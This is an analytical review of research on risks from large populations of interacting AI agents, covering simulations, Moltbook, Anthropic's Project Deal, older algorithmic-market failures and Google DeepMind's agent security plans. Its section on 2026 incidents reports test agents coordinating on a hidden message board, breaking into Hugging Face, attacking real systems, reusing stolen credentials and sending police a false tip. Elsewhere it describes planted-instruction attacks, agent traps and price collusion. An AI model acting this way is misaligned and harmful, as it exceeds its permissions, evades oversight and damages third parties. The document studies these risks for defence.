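A natural objection is that agents in a dramatic simulation do what their script encourages. In *Emergence World*, aigovernancelead lists the engineered tools and incentives among the limitations, along with the small number of agents. The published prompts strengthen the objection. Every agent had to maintain an "influence" score, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, right before a reminder that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist's role included "Take what you can".

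The prompts also undermine one of the team's findings. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. But the prompt urged every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, so a run of hugs is poor evidence of imitation. The company's claim of the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate", quoted by Verdict, calls for similar caution, because the agent was a character in a town whose rules let residents vote to delete one another.

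The researchers can fairly reply that the role descriptions did not dictate everything. All the worlds had the same prompts, yet the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed them throughout. The risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok and in 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude. In the mixed world, the conflict mediator, which had orders to stir up trouble, committed only three crimes, while the resource strategist committed 114, though both ran on Gemini.

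This reply shows that models respond differently to the same invitation, but not how often they would misbehave without one, or whether a model that burns down a simulated police station would damage a real business. Rerunning the worlds without the violent cues would help, and other researchers could do it because Emergence AI has released its prompts. Akkil and colleagues say their observations illustrate what can happen and are not causal claims about the models.

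The objection applies less to Anthropic's sabotage experiment, because the agents had a routine programming job and no invented personalities, and Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents may still have suspected they were being tested, as one did in Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents. Researchers can reduce that suspicion by giving agents access to the real internet, but they then lose control of the conditions. In Shaastra, Adam Binksmith, whose organisation AI Digest has run such a group for more than a year, compared it to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study.

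*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in repeated games on a network. Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, but individual agents did not behave like individual people. Matching human group behaviour therefore does not show that a simulation is realistic, and the match could easily disappear under new conditions.

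### A market of 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market in which 100 customer agents ordered from 300 business agents representing either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who pays $18 for an order that meets all her requirements gains $22. If she pays $18 at a restaurant without the parking she asked for, she loses $18. The researchers compared the total gain with the best possible result and with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes.

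When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse with ordinary search, though the leading commercial models still beat the cheapest-restaurant rule. These results help balance the more dramatic experiments by showing that agents for different principals can trade to their customers' benefit.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on speed instead of price or quality. The warning is reasonable, but the business agents could not learn from one sale to the next, so the experiment did not show this happening. A test of a single customer agent would also reveal the bias, but in a market where nearly every buyer shares it, the fastest seller gains a large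 advantage.

When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's summary describes this as a decline with scale, but the number of agents in the market stayed the same, and each customer only had a longer list to read.

### What better models and clearer instructions fix

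Newer models were usually harder to fool. Some businesses in the Microsoft market used fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions to attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used planted instructions. The same trend appears in Anthropic's tests of lying and sabotage.

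Other failures may persist as models improve. Every model in the Microsoft market, including the strongest, favoured the first offer, although those models are now more than a year old. There is no sign that copies of a better model will make more varied choices. Price collusion could get worse, since a more capable agent should see more easily that a price war hurts every seller. Anthropic doesn't break down its pricing results by model, so this is a guess.

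Assigning roles did little for the agents building a game, but telling agents whose interests to put first can greatly affect how much they cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games in which selfish play harms the group. In a game about contributing to a common fund, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time when the researchers prompted it for concern for the group, and 8 per cent when they prompted it for selfishness. However, a user may do better by choosing the selfish prompt.

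### Does the danger grow with the group?

Willis and colleagues, one of whom also works at Google DeepMind, studied that temptation by simulating 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. The users' agents played in groups of either 4 or 64. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the groups had achieved these shares of the possible range of benefit:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
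|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

These large differences, averaged over 100 runs, come partly from the rules of the games. In the first game, each player either keeps a dollar or puts it into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 50 cents of her own dollar in a group of four, but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. Contributing therefore costs more in the larger group, whether the players are AI agents, people or simple programs. The agents also had no way to communicate, and each followed a fixed program written before play began. The results are stronger evidence about the risks of large anonymous groups than about language models in particular.

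A group's size can also change which outcome it reaches. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that met in pairs and earned points if both chose the same word from a choice of two. To simulate very large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible recent history, then drew choices from those records. In spot checks, the simulations closely matched the real models.

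Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when it chose alone, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", so a test of one agent would have predicted the wrong winner. Above a certain size, adding agents no longer changed the result. A large enough testbed could therefore stand in for a much larger population, but the necessary size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

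A group may also get stuck on a choice that its members would not normally make. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked them to pick a side. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that one formula described nearly all the results:

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

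P is the chance that an agent picks opinion A. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1 if everyone else supports B to 1 if everyone else supports A. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own preference for A.

For example, with β = 2 and a mild preference for A (h = 0.1), an agent in an evenly split group picks A 60 per cent of the time. If everyone else supports B, it picks A less than 3 per cent of the time, so a group that starts out supporting B tends to stay there. With a stronger preference of h = 0.6, an agent facing unanimous opposition still picks A about 17 per cent of the time, which is enough for the group to eventually move to A.

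Outsiders can change a group's opinion even after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents running the model Gemma 3 and added 35 stubborn agents that never changed their opinion on how to classify gender. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. They write that small numbers of adversaries can tip a group, but 35 out of 85 agents is not a small number. They also use "misaligned" to mean only that the group ended up opposite to its usual choice, which need not be harmful.

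In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), twelve agents running a small Llama model decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, while up to six hostile agents always voted to dismiss. When the hostile agents left, the group's average behaviour returned towards its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the formula also predicts recovery when conformity is weak compared with preference. But the prompt rewarded agents for agreeing with their partners, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they would conform without that reward.

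Magistrali and Shani's more useful result is that they could predict the effect of an attack from records of the group's normal behaviour. With four hostile agents, they predicted an average dismissal rate of 65.4 per cent and measured 65.8 per cent. The same method worked for groups of 24 and 48. This is an early answer to the funding call's request for ways to predict group behaviour, though it needs records of the group itself and not just tests of its members. An agent working alone dismissed two alerts at rates about 4 percentage points apart, but in the group the rates were 28 points apart and in the opposite order.

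*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of group size. It used a simulated financial market with 100 to 2,000 agents, including some that spread misleading information to push up a price. The researchers counted a run as a collapse when the misleading information spread widely and the market also suffered a severe price distortion or a shortage of willing traders. In a market of 100 agents, about five harmful ones (4.7 per cent) were enough to cause a collapse in half the runs. In a market of 2,000, it took 44 (2.2 per cent).

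Whether a larger market is more dangerous therefore depends on how the number of harmful agents grows with market size. If 3 per cent of agents are harmful, the small market will usually survive and the large one will usually collapse, but if each market has ten harmful agents, the large one is safer. Doubling the average number of contacts per agent lowered the collapse threshold by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist hardly changed it. Conformity mattered much more in De Marzo's experiment, possibly because every agent there could already see every other.

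If the trend continued to a million agents, roughly 0.5 per cent of them, or about 5,500, would be enough to cause a collapse, but the largest market tested was 500 times smaller. The study also provides little evidence about language models, because most of its agents followed simple coded rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the threshold fell from 4.75 per cent at 100 agents to 3 per cent at 1,000, nearly the same drop as with them. They leave testing a market run entirely by language models to future work.

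## What deployed agents and automated markets have shown

Deployed agents work under conditions that simulations lack, such as real owners, real money and uninvited attackers. But it is often hard to tell whether they affected one another. A thousand shopping agents that each buy a washing machine from the same website are only acting side by side. They interact if one agent's action changes what another does, for example if early purchases push up the price for later buyers. Agents acting side by side can still do harm if they all make the same mistake, but better rules for dealings between agents would not prevent that harm.

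### How many agents were on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. People set up the agents, typically with an agent program called OpenClaw, and the agents post, comment and vote. The site became famous within days because its agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion and write manifestos against humanity.

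Moltbook's own figures count registered agents, and registration is free. The security firm Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Anyone could have added millions more with a simple script. Moltbook later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

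Far fewer agents were active than the number on the homepage. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) counted about 39,500 accounts that posted in the first 17 days. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found 181,585 that had posted or commented by mid-June. Only 30,076 of those ran on a regular schedule and wrote at least ten items, about 1 per cent of the homepage number.

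### Who wrote the posts?

An agent's owner writes the files that set its personality, beliefs and posting habits, and can tell it to post at any moment. People could also post directly. Wiz did so with a basic web request, and 10a Labs notes that people could get past the test meant to keep them out. A post might therefore come from an agent acting on its own, an agent following its owner's instructions or a person.

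Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. Without human intervention, an OpenClaw agent wakes on a fixed cycle, usually every four hours or more, so its posts should be evenly spaced. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a ratio above 1. Li treats accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

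These percentages are rough. An account can post irregularly without human help, and the ratio had no significant association with promotional wording or with the owners' profiles. Li therefore relies on evidence from a security failure that took the site offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, as one would expect if people were steering them. But Li also reports a surge of regular accounts in the days after the restart and says these agents needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation.

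The outage may also have distorted the ratio. Unless the calculation excluded the outage, an agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap would score about 1.5 and so count as human-influenced.

Li also traced six themes that had made the site famous to the first account that posted on each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. This is weak evidence, because six accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would have had a 37 per cent chance of including no autonomous ones. Li describes a more telling check by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

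The volume of activity is also misleading. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which points to a coordinated script.

### Did the agents respond to one another?

Most exchanges on Moltbook were shallow. Li mapped which agents commented on whose posts and found that about 1 per cent of the links ran both ways, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. Almost 94 per cent of comments answered a post directly instead of continuing a conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a thin imitation of human social media, or that social behaviour among agents is very different from human conversation.

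De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site and found that, in aggregate, the activity shared many statistical patterns with human forums. For example, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in each post faded with time. These patterns are weak evidence that the agents were socialising, because any site that shows popular posts to more readers will tend to produce them.

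Researchers disagree about whether the agents adapted. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that they barely adjusted to one another, however active they were. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities, but had little real dialogue. Both findings can be true if agents adapt to a crowd but not to individual partners. The adaptation may also have come from the agents' owners, who could have rewritten their instructions when a certain style earned more votes.

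Lai and colleagues found that each agent's output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like that of other agents. Agents in Anthropic's experiments similarly kept giving their stories the same title. A minority of the agents Lai and colleagues studied stayed varied. The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the varied agents tended to supply unusual material and change that material when the output grew repetitive.

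Communities with more of these inventive agents also had more varied output from everyone else. Agents may have influenced one another, or inventive owners may prefer livelier communities. The cause of the general narrowing is just as unclear, because the same agents might have become repetitive writing alone, and nobody kept a matching group off the site for comparison.

### Moltbook's security failures

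Wiz got into the site's database within minutes. It contained login keys for every registered agent, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to other companies' services. Anyone could also edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. An attacker could therefore have put an instruction in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, but Wiz does not report that anyone else changed posts. With Wiz's help, the site fixed the flaws in a little over three hours.

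This failure could have affected a whole population of agents even if none of them had interacted, because the flaw was in the platform they shared. The platform's founder said he had written none of its code and had left that work to AI.

10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 public posts and classed 18.28 per cent as harmful. Most of those were in a category for manipulative rhetoric, which 10a Labs says may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48 per cent of the total, and a security specialist checked them. At that rate, an agent that read 50 posts at random would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

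10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed the instructions they read. Its data therefore show that agents were exposed, but not whether they were infected or whether an attack on Moltbook would have grown into a cascade.

### Agents that traded for people

Interaction is much easier to establish in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because the agents had to reach agreements with one another. Anthropic set up a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

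That was one of four markets that Anthropic ran at the same time with the same people. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

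People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. If people can't tell that their deals are worse, a regulator that waited for complaints would miss the problem.

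Project Deal gives unusually good evidence of cause and effect because participants were assigned models at random. It is less informative about open markets because the participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another, all the agents came from one company, and that company could read every message. No goods changed hands in the two markets used to compare the models.

### The break-ins of 2026

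On 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots". According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said that current systems were not powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. The best-documented incidents took place during security tests at OpenAI, where the agents interacted, and at Anthropic, where they acted alone.

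OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that broke out of a test of their hacking ability in July. They entered some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. They then divided the work, traded help and adopted one another's goals. One agent doubted whether an action was authorised but went ahead after another posted "GO". Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

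SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* cites an independent review by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

This is the clearest case so far of unplanned group behaviour among agents outside a multi-agent experiment. The difficulty of the tasks seems to have driven it. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the test tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. But all the agents belonged to one company, an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and the agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later repeated the test with the set-up it uses for ChatGPT and found that this could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.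 The incident is therefore weak evidence of how readily agents with different owners would work together.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude reached the internet because of a mistake in the set-up and broke into real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation because a made-up company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Each of the four agents eventually recognised that the target was real, but none stopped for that reason. The paper reports no contact between agents, though the victim could easily have mistaken four runs making the same error for a coordinated attack.

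In another of the six runs, Claude published harmful software, believing the site it was using was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems installed the software within about an hour. One was a security company's automatic scanner, and Claude used the scanner's credentials to get further into that company's systems. In this case the failure did spread from one owner's agent to other owners' machines, though those machines were running ordinary programs rather than AI agents.

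Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告* ("Google's chief scientist warns"), mentions a later case in which Claude, also during a test, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a spam filter stopped. Apart from the events at OpenAI, these incidents are warnings about what a single agent can do, and they would have been just as worrying if no other agents existed.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

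Programs with different owners have traded with one another for decades, and regulators have examined one of their failures in detail. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

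At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

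All that trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading with one another, the program sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. Trading in individual shares was still disrupted, because many automated traders had rules that made them withdraw when prices moved sharply. Each withdrawal was prudent, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before, including some at one cent. The authorities later cancelled these trades.

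The crash is good evidence that sensible rules can combine badly. It also gives some support to circuit breakers, since even a short pause helped the futures market. But the pause worked partly because every trade in that contract went through a single exchange, and agents on the open internet have no equivalent.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Interacting programs can also do harm so slowly that nobody notices. German petrol stations began to use pricing software widely around 2017. The law requires them to report price changes as they make them, so researchers can follow prices almost minute by minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2020) used these records to study how the software affected profit margins.

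The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average after adoption, but only at stations with local competition. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not rise if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise is a little over 2 cents.

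Better demand prediction alone probably does not explain the higher margins, because stations without competitors should then have gained too. The increase also began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. A price cut wins few customers if the rival's program matches it at once. The researchers could not inspect the programs, however, so they inferred this explanation from prices.

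### What the older programs have in common with today's agents

Language-model agents share the features that caused trouble in these two markets. They serve competing owners, act faster than people can supervise, and respond to one another's responses. They differ in other ways:

| | Trading programs in 2010 | Petrol-pricing software | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they react to | Prices, volumes and orders | Mainly rivals' prices and demand | Anything they can read, including a stranger's instructions |
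| How they can coordinate | Through the market | Through prices | Through prices or by open agreement |
| Usual speed | Fractions of a second | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Who can halt them all | The exchange, within its own market | Nobody directly | Usually nobody |

Some of the differences make agents safer. An agent can recognise that a price is absurd and ask its owner what to do, which the selling program of 2010 could not do. Agents are also too slow to repeat that crash second by second. Other differences add risks. A message can persuade an agent to change its prices, and agents can propose price agreements in plain language, as they did in Anthropic's simulated market. Petrol stations' pricing software could do neither. Many agents also run on a handful of models, while rival trading firms mostly wrote their own programs, so agents may be more likely to make the same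 mistake at once.

The older cases therefore make feedback loops and quiet overcharging credible risks for agents, though their figures don't apply to agents. For example, petrol-pricing software raised margins by 28 per cent, but this is no reason to expect the same increase from agents.

### What observation can establish

A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible, and after July 2026 nobody can reasonably doubt that agents will sometimes organise themselves without permission. Measuring how often something happens also requires counting the times it doesn't. Anthropic could give such a count, six runs in 141,006, because it held all the records, but the figure applies only to tests in which the company had asked its models to hack.

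Having the records doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them in time. According to OpenAI, the first message between its agents dates from 12 May, and one of its teams saw activity on the board later that month. The people who handled a July outage caused by the agents did not understand the board's significance, and the alert that exposed the affair came on 19 July. Understanding the logs is harder when they are split among hundreds of owners, though regulators may be able to obtain some of the logs. Liu reports that the European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents.

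Even a public record is ambiguous if the accounts' owners are unknown. Fifty Moltbook accounts that praise the same product may be fifty people's agents or one person's script, and only the first case would be a multi-principal system.

Causes are even harder to identify without a comparison group. The petrol study had stations without competitors, and Project Deal used random assignment, but Moltbook had neither. Even detailed records may not be enough. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators could see the orders in the futures market and the accounts behind them, but their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016.

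As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of how often agents with different owners deal with one another. The number of registered agents is a poor substitute, as Moltbook shows. A better measure would be the number of completed transactions between agents with different owners. Marketplaces and payment companies could publish that total without revealing who bought what. Without such a count, nobody can tell whether Rohin Shah was right in June to expect agents to be widespread within months.

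## How population risks enter Google's agent security plan

Google DeepMind published two security documents on 18 June 2026, a week after the research fund opened. The *AI Control Roadmap* plans security for agents inside Google by treating them as possible insider threats. The risks of large groups appear mainly in *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a paper for policymakers that makes multi-agent systems one of its three layers. The paper seems to offer more open questions than finished safeguards for that layer.

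In the company's announcement, Shah and Flynn describe the policymakers' paper in a few lines. *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* (2026), an essay on yage.ai, covers the paper in much more detail. But it is a second-hand account that mixes description with opinion, so it is weaker evidence of what the paper contains than the announcement.

### The three layers

The layers are individual agents, multi-agent systems and the wider ecosystem. According to the essay, the paper adapts established parts of corporate security for individual agents: identity and access control, secure software development, and monitoring, which includes a second AI model that reviews an agent's reasoning. For example, a shopper's agent might receive a payment credential that works for one purchase of up to $500 and expires on Friday. Someone who hijacked the agent could then steal no more than $500.

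Shah and Flynn describe the ecosystem layer as helping cyber defenders and building resilience. This layer matters for population-level risk because the victims of a group failure may own none of the agents involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and could only detect the intrusion, limit the damage and recover.

The multi-agent layer is based on the claim that safeguards for single agents may fail completely when applied to a group. Other researchers agree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that securing agents in isolation cannot stop some threats, such as secret communication between agents that look harmless. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a separate layer because failures there arise from the interaction between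 agents rather than from any one agent. This classification is logical, but it does not show how often such failures occur.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body that Google helped to found, discusses what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak secrets if someone plants an instruction in what it reads. One proposed defence for single agents is never to give an agent all three at once.

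Suppose a shop follows this rule by having one agent read customers' emails, another look up their accounts, and a third send the replies. Each agent complies on its own, but if they exchange messages freely, the group has all three abilities and the shop loses much of the protection it wanted. The shop can fix this by applying the rule to the whole group, since it owns all three agents. If the agents belonged to three businesses, the combination might go unnoticed.

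### What the paper offers for groups

According to the essay, the paper describes three "systemic traps", which are dangers in the environment that agents share. Many agents may rush for the same resource and overload it. Agents may also amplify a false signal as they react to one another. The paper compares this to the 2010 flash crash. Finally, hostile content may arrive in harmless-looking fragments that become dangerous only when agents combine them.

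The essay concludes that the answer to all these risks is circuit breakers and market design, not firewalls. That fits overload and runaway reactions, which produce sudden movements that a breaker can detect, but not the fragments of information, because prices and traffic may look normal while agents assemble them. A defence against fragments would have to inspect the information where agents combine it.

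The paper also deals with responsibility in long chains of work. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the management writer Chester Barnard, who used it for the range of orders that an employee accepts without question. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs. That agent asks a second one to list all files that nobody has opened for a year, and a third to delete them. The list includes tax records that the company must keep for seven years. Every agent has carried out its instructions correctly, but none had both the information and the responsibility to object.

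As a remedy, the paper proposes a delegation protocol, a set of rules for handing work from one agent to another. The essay suggests recording who assigned a task, why, and what conditions the finished work must meet, and providing a way to raise problems. If the deleting agent had been told that the purpose was to save money without breaking any legal duty, it would have grounds to stop and ask. But a full explanation between businesses can disclose information that one side wants to keep private. For example, a shopper's agent that explained its reasons to a sales agent might reveal the $500 limit it was meant to hide.

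The paper also discusses reputation systems. The essay's author thinks it is too early to build them because long-lived agents that trade repeatedly don't exist yet. That is only partly right, because about 30,000 Moltbook accounts were posting on a regular schedule by mid-June. These agents were persistent, but they mostly wrote posts and did not trade.

The difference in wording between the layers may be the best clue to how ready the measures are. According to the essay, the part on individual agents often uses "should" and "must", while the part on groups mostly uses "could", "may" and "research". This is one reader's impression, but it fits the evidence, since companies have years of experience restricting access to their systems and very little experience governing other people's agents.

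### What Google asked of governments

In Google DeepMind's announcement, Shah and Flynn asked industry, policymakers and academics to make layered security a shared priority and to agree on best practices and standards. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees with office* reports that the company also warned on X of a "narrow window" for settling security protocols before multi-agent systems spread around the world. Neither the announcement nor the reported warning names a law, a regulator or a deadline.

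The warning is also hard to reconcile with the exploratory tone of the multi-agent layer. Governments can't sensibly set protocols for problems whose solutions nobody has tested. If they wait for tests, people will come to depend on whatever protocols companies have already released, which, according to the funding call, are very hard to replace. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the simpler parts early, such as how an agent proves which business it acts for, and leave reputation and market rules open to change.

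### How one piece of hostile content can affect many agents

The term "systemic traps" comes from *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues. The paper classifies online content made to misdirect or exploit the agents that read it. It sorts these traps by whether they target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the person supervising it, or the way agents interact. Systemic traps are the last kind.

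One piece of content can affect many agents because those with similar training data, goals or underlying models tend to respond to the same signal in the same way. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a carefully written news headline that leads many financial agents to sell at once. The headline contains no instruction, so a filter for hidden commands would not flag it. Each agent might even be responding sensibly to what it has read, but the combined sales cause damage.

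Using a variety of models reduces the chance that a hostile page misleads every agent. Suppose 1,000 agents read the same page, which has a 2 per cent chance of misleading any given model. If all the agents run on one model and respond identically, there is a 2 per cent chance that the page misleads all 1,000. If they are split equally among four unrelated models, the chance that it misleads at least one group of 250 rises to almost 8 per cent, but the chance that it misleads all four groups falls to about one in six million.

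The average number of misled agents is 20 in both cases. Variety therefore makes small failures more common and total failure much rarer, which is usually better for society. Real models are less independent than this because companies train them on similar data, so the benefit would be smaller.

Hostile content can also spread between agents, so an attacker may need to reach only one. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which a single hostile image, placed in one agent's memory, spread through paired conversations until nearly every agent in a large simulated population misbehaved. Variety may help less against a false claim that agents repeat to one another, because later agents get it from a source they trust and never see the hostile page it came from.

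Franklin and colleagues list five kinds of systemic trap. For most of them, the best evidence shows that the underlying failure can happen, not that an attacker can cause it at will:

| Systemic trap | What the attacker tries to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Send many agents after one limited resource | Anthropic's agents made 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, with no attacker |
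| Interdependence cascade | Start a chain of reactions | The 2010 flash crash, to which one trader's deceptive orders may have contributed |
| Tacit collusion | Give competing agents a shared signal for raising prices | Higher margins at German petrol stations, with no planted signal |
| Compositional fragments | Spread a harmful instruction over several harmless-looking sources | Tests on language models, where a hidden trigger worked only when all its parts were present |
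| Sybil attack | Make one party's agents look like many independent voices | Simulated fake agents that pushed a group to a wrong answer |

Public statements about the paper have been stronger than the paper. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin says that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper describes systemic traps as a more theoretical threat that should emerge as agent economies grow, and it calls for more research on them. Both statements can be true, because one successful demonstration counts as a proof of concept for a whole category. But a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that the same attack would work on thousands of agents with different owners and safeguards.

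### How far the research shaped the plan

The research and the plan clearly overlap in people and ideas. Shah speaks for the fund and co-wrote both the security announcement and the roadmap. In June, he told MIT Technology Review that agents which follow instructions from other agents create a whole new class of risk, which the multi-agent layer also covers. According to the essay, the policymakers' paper takes up the idea that AGI may first appear as a network of agents. That idea is central to *Distributional AGI Safety*, one of the three documents that inspired the funding call. The fund and the policymakers' paper therefore seem to draw on the same earlier theory from the company.

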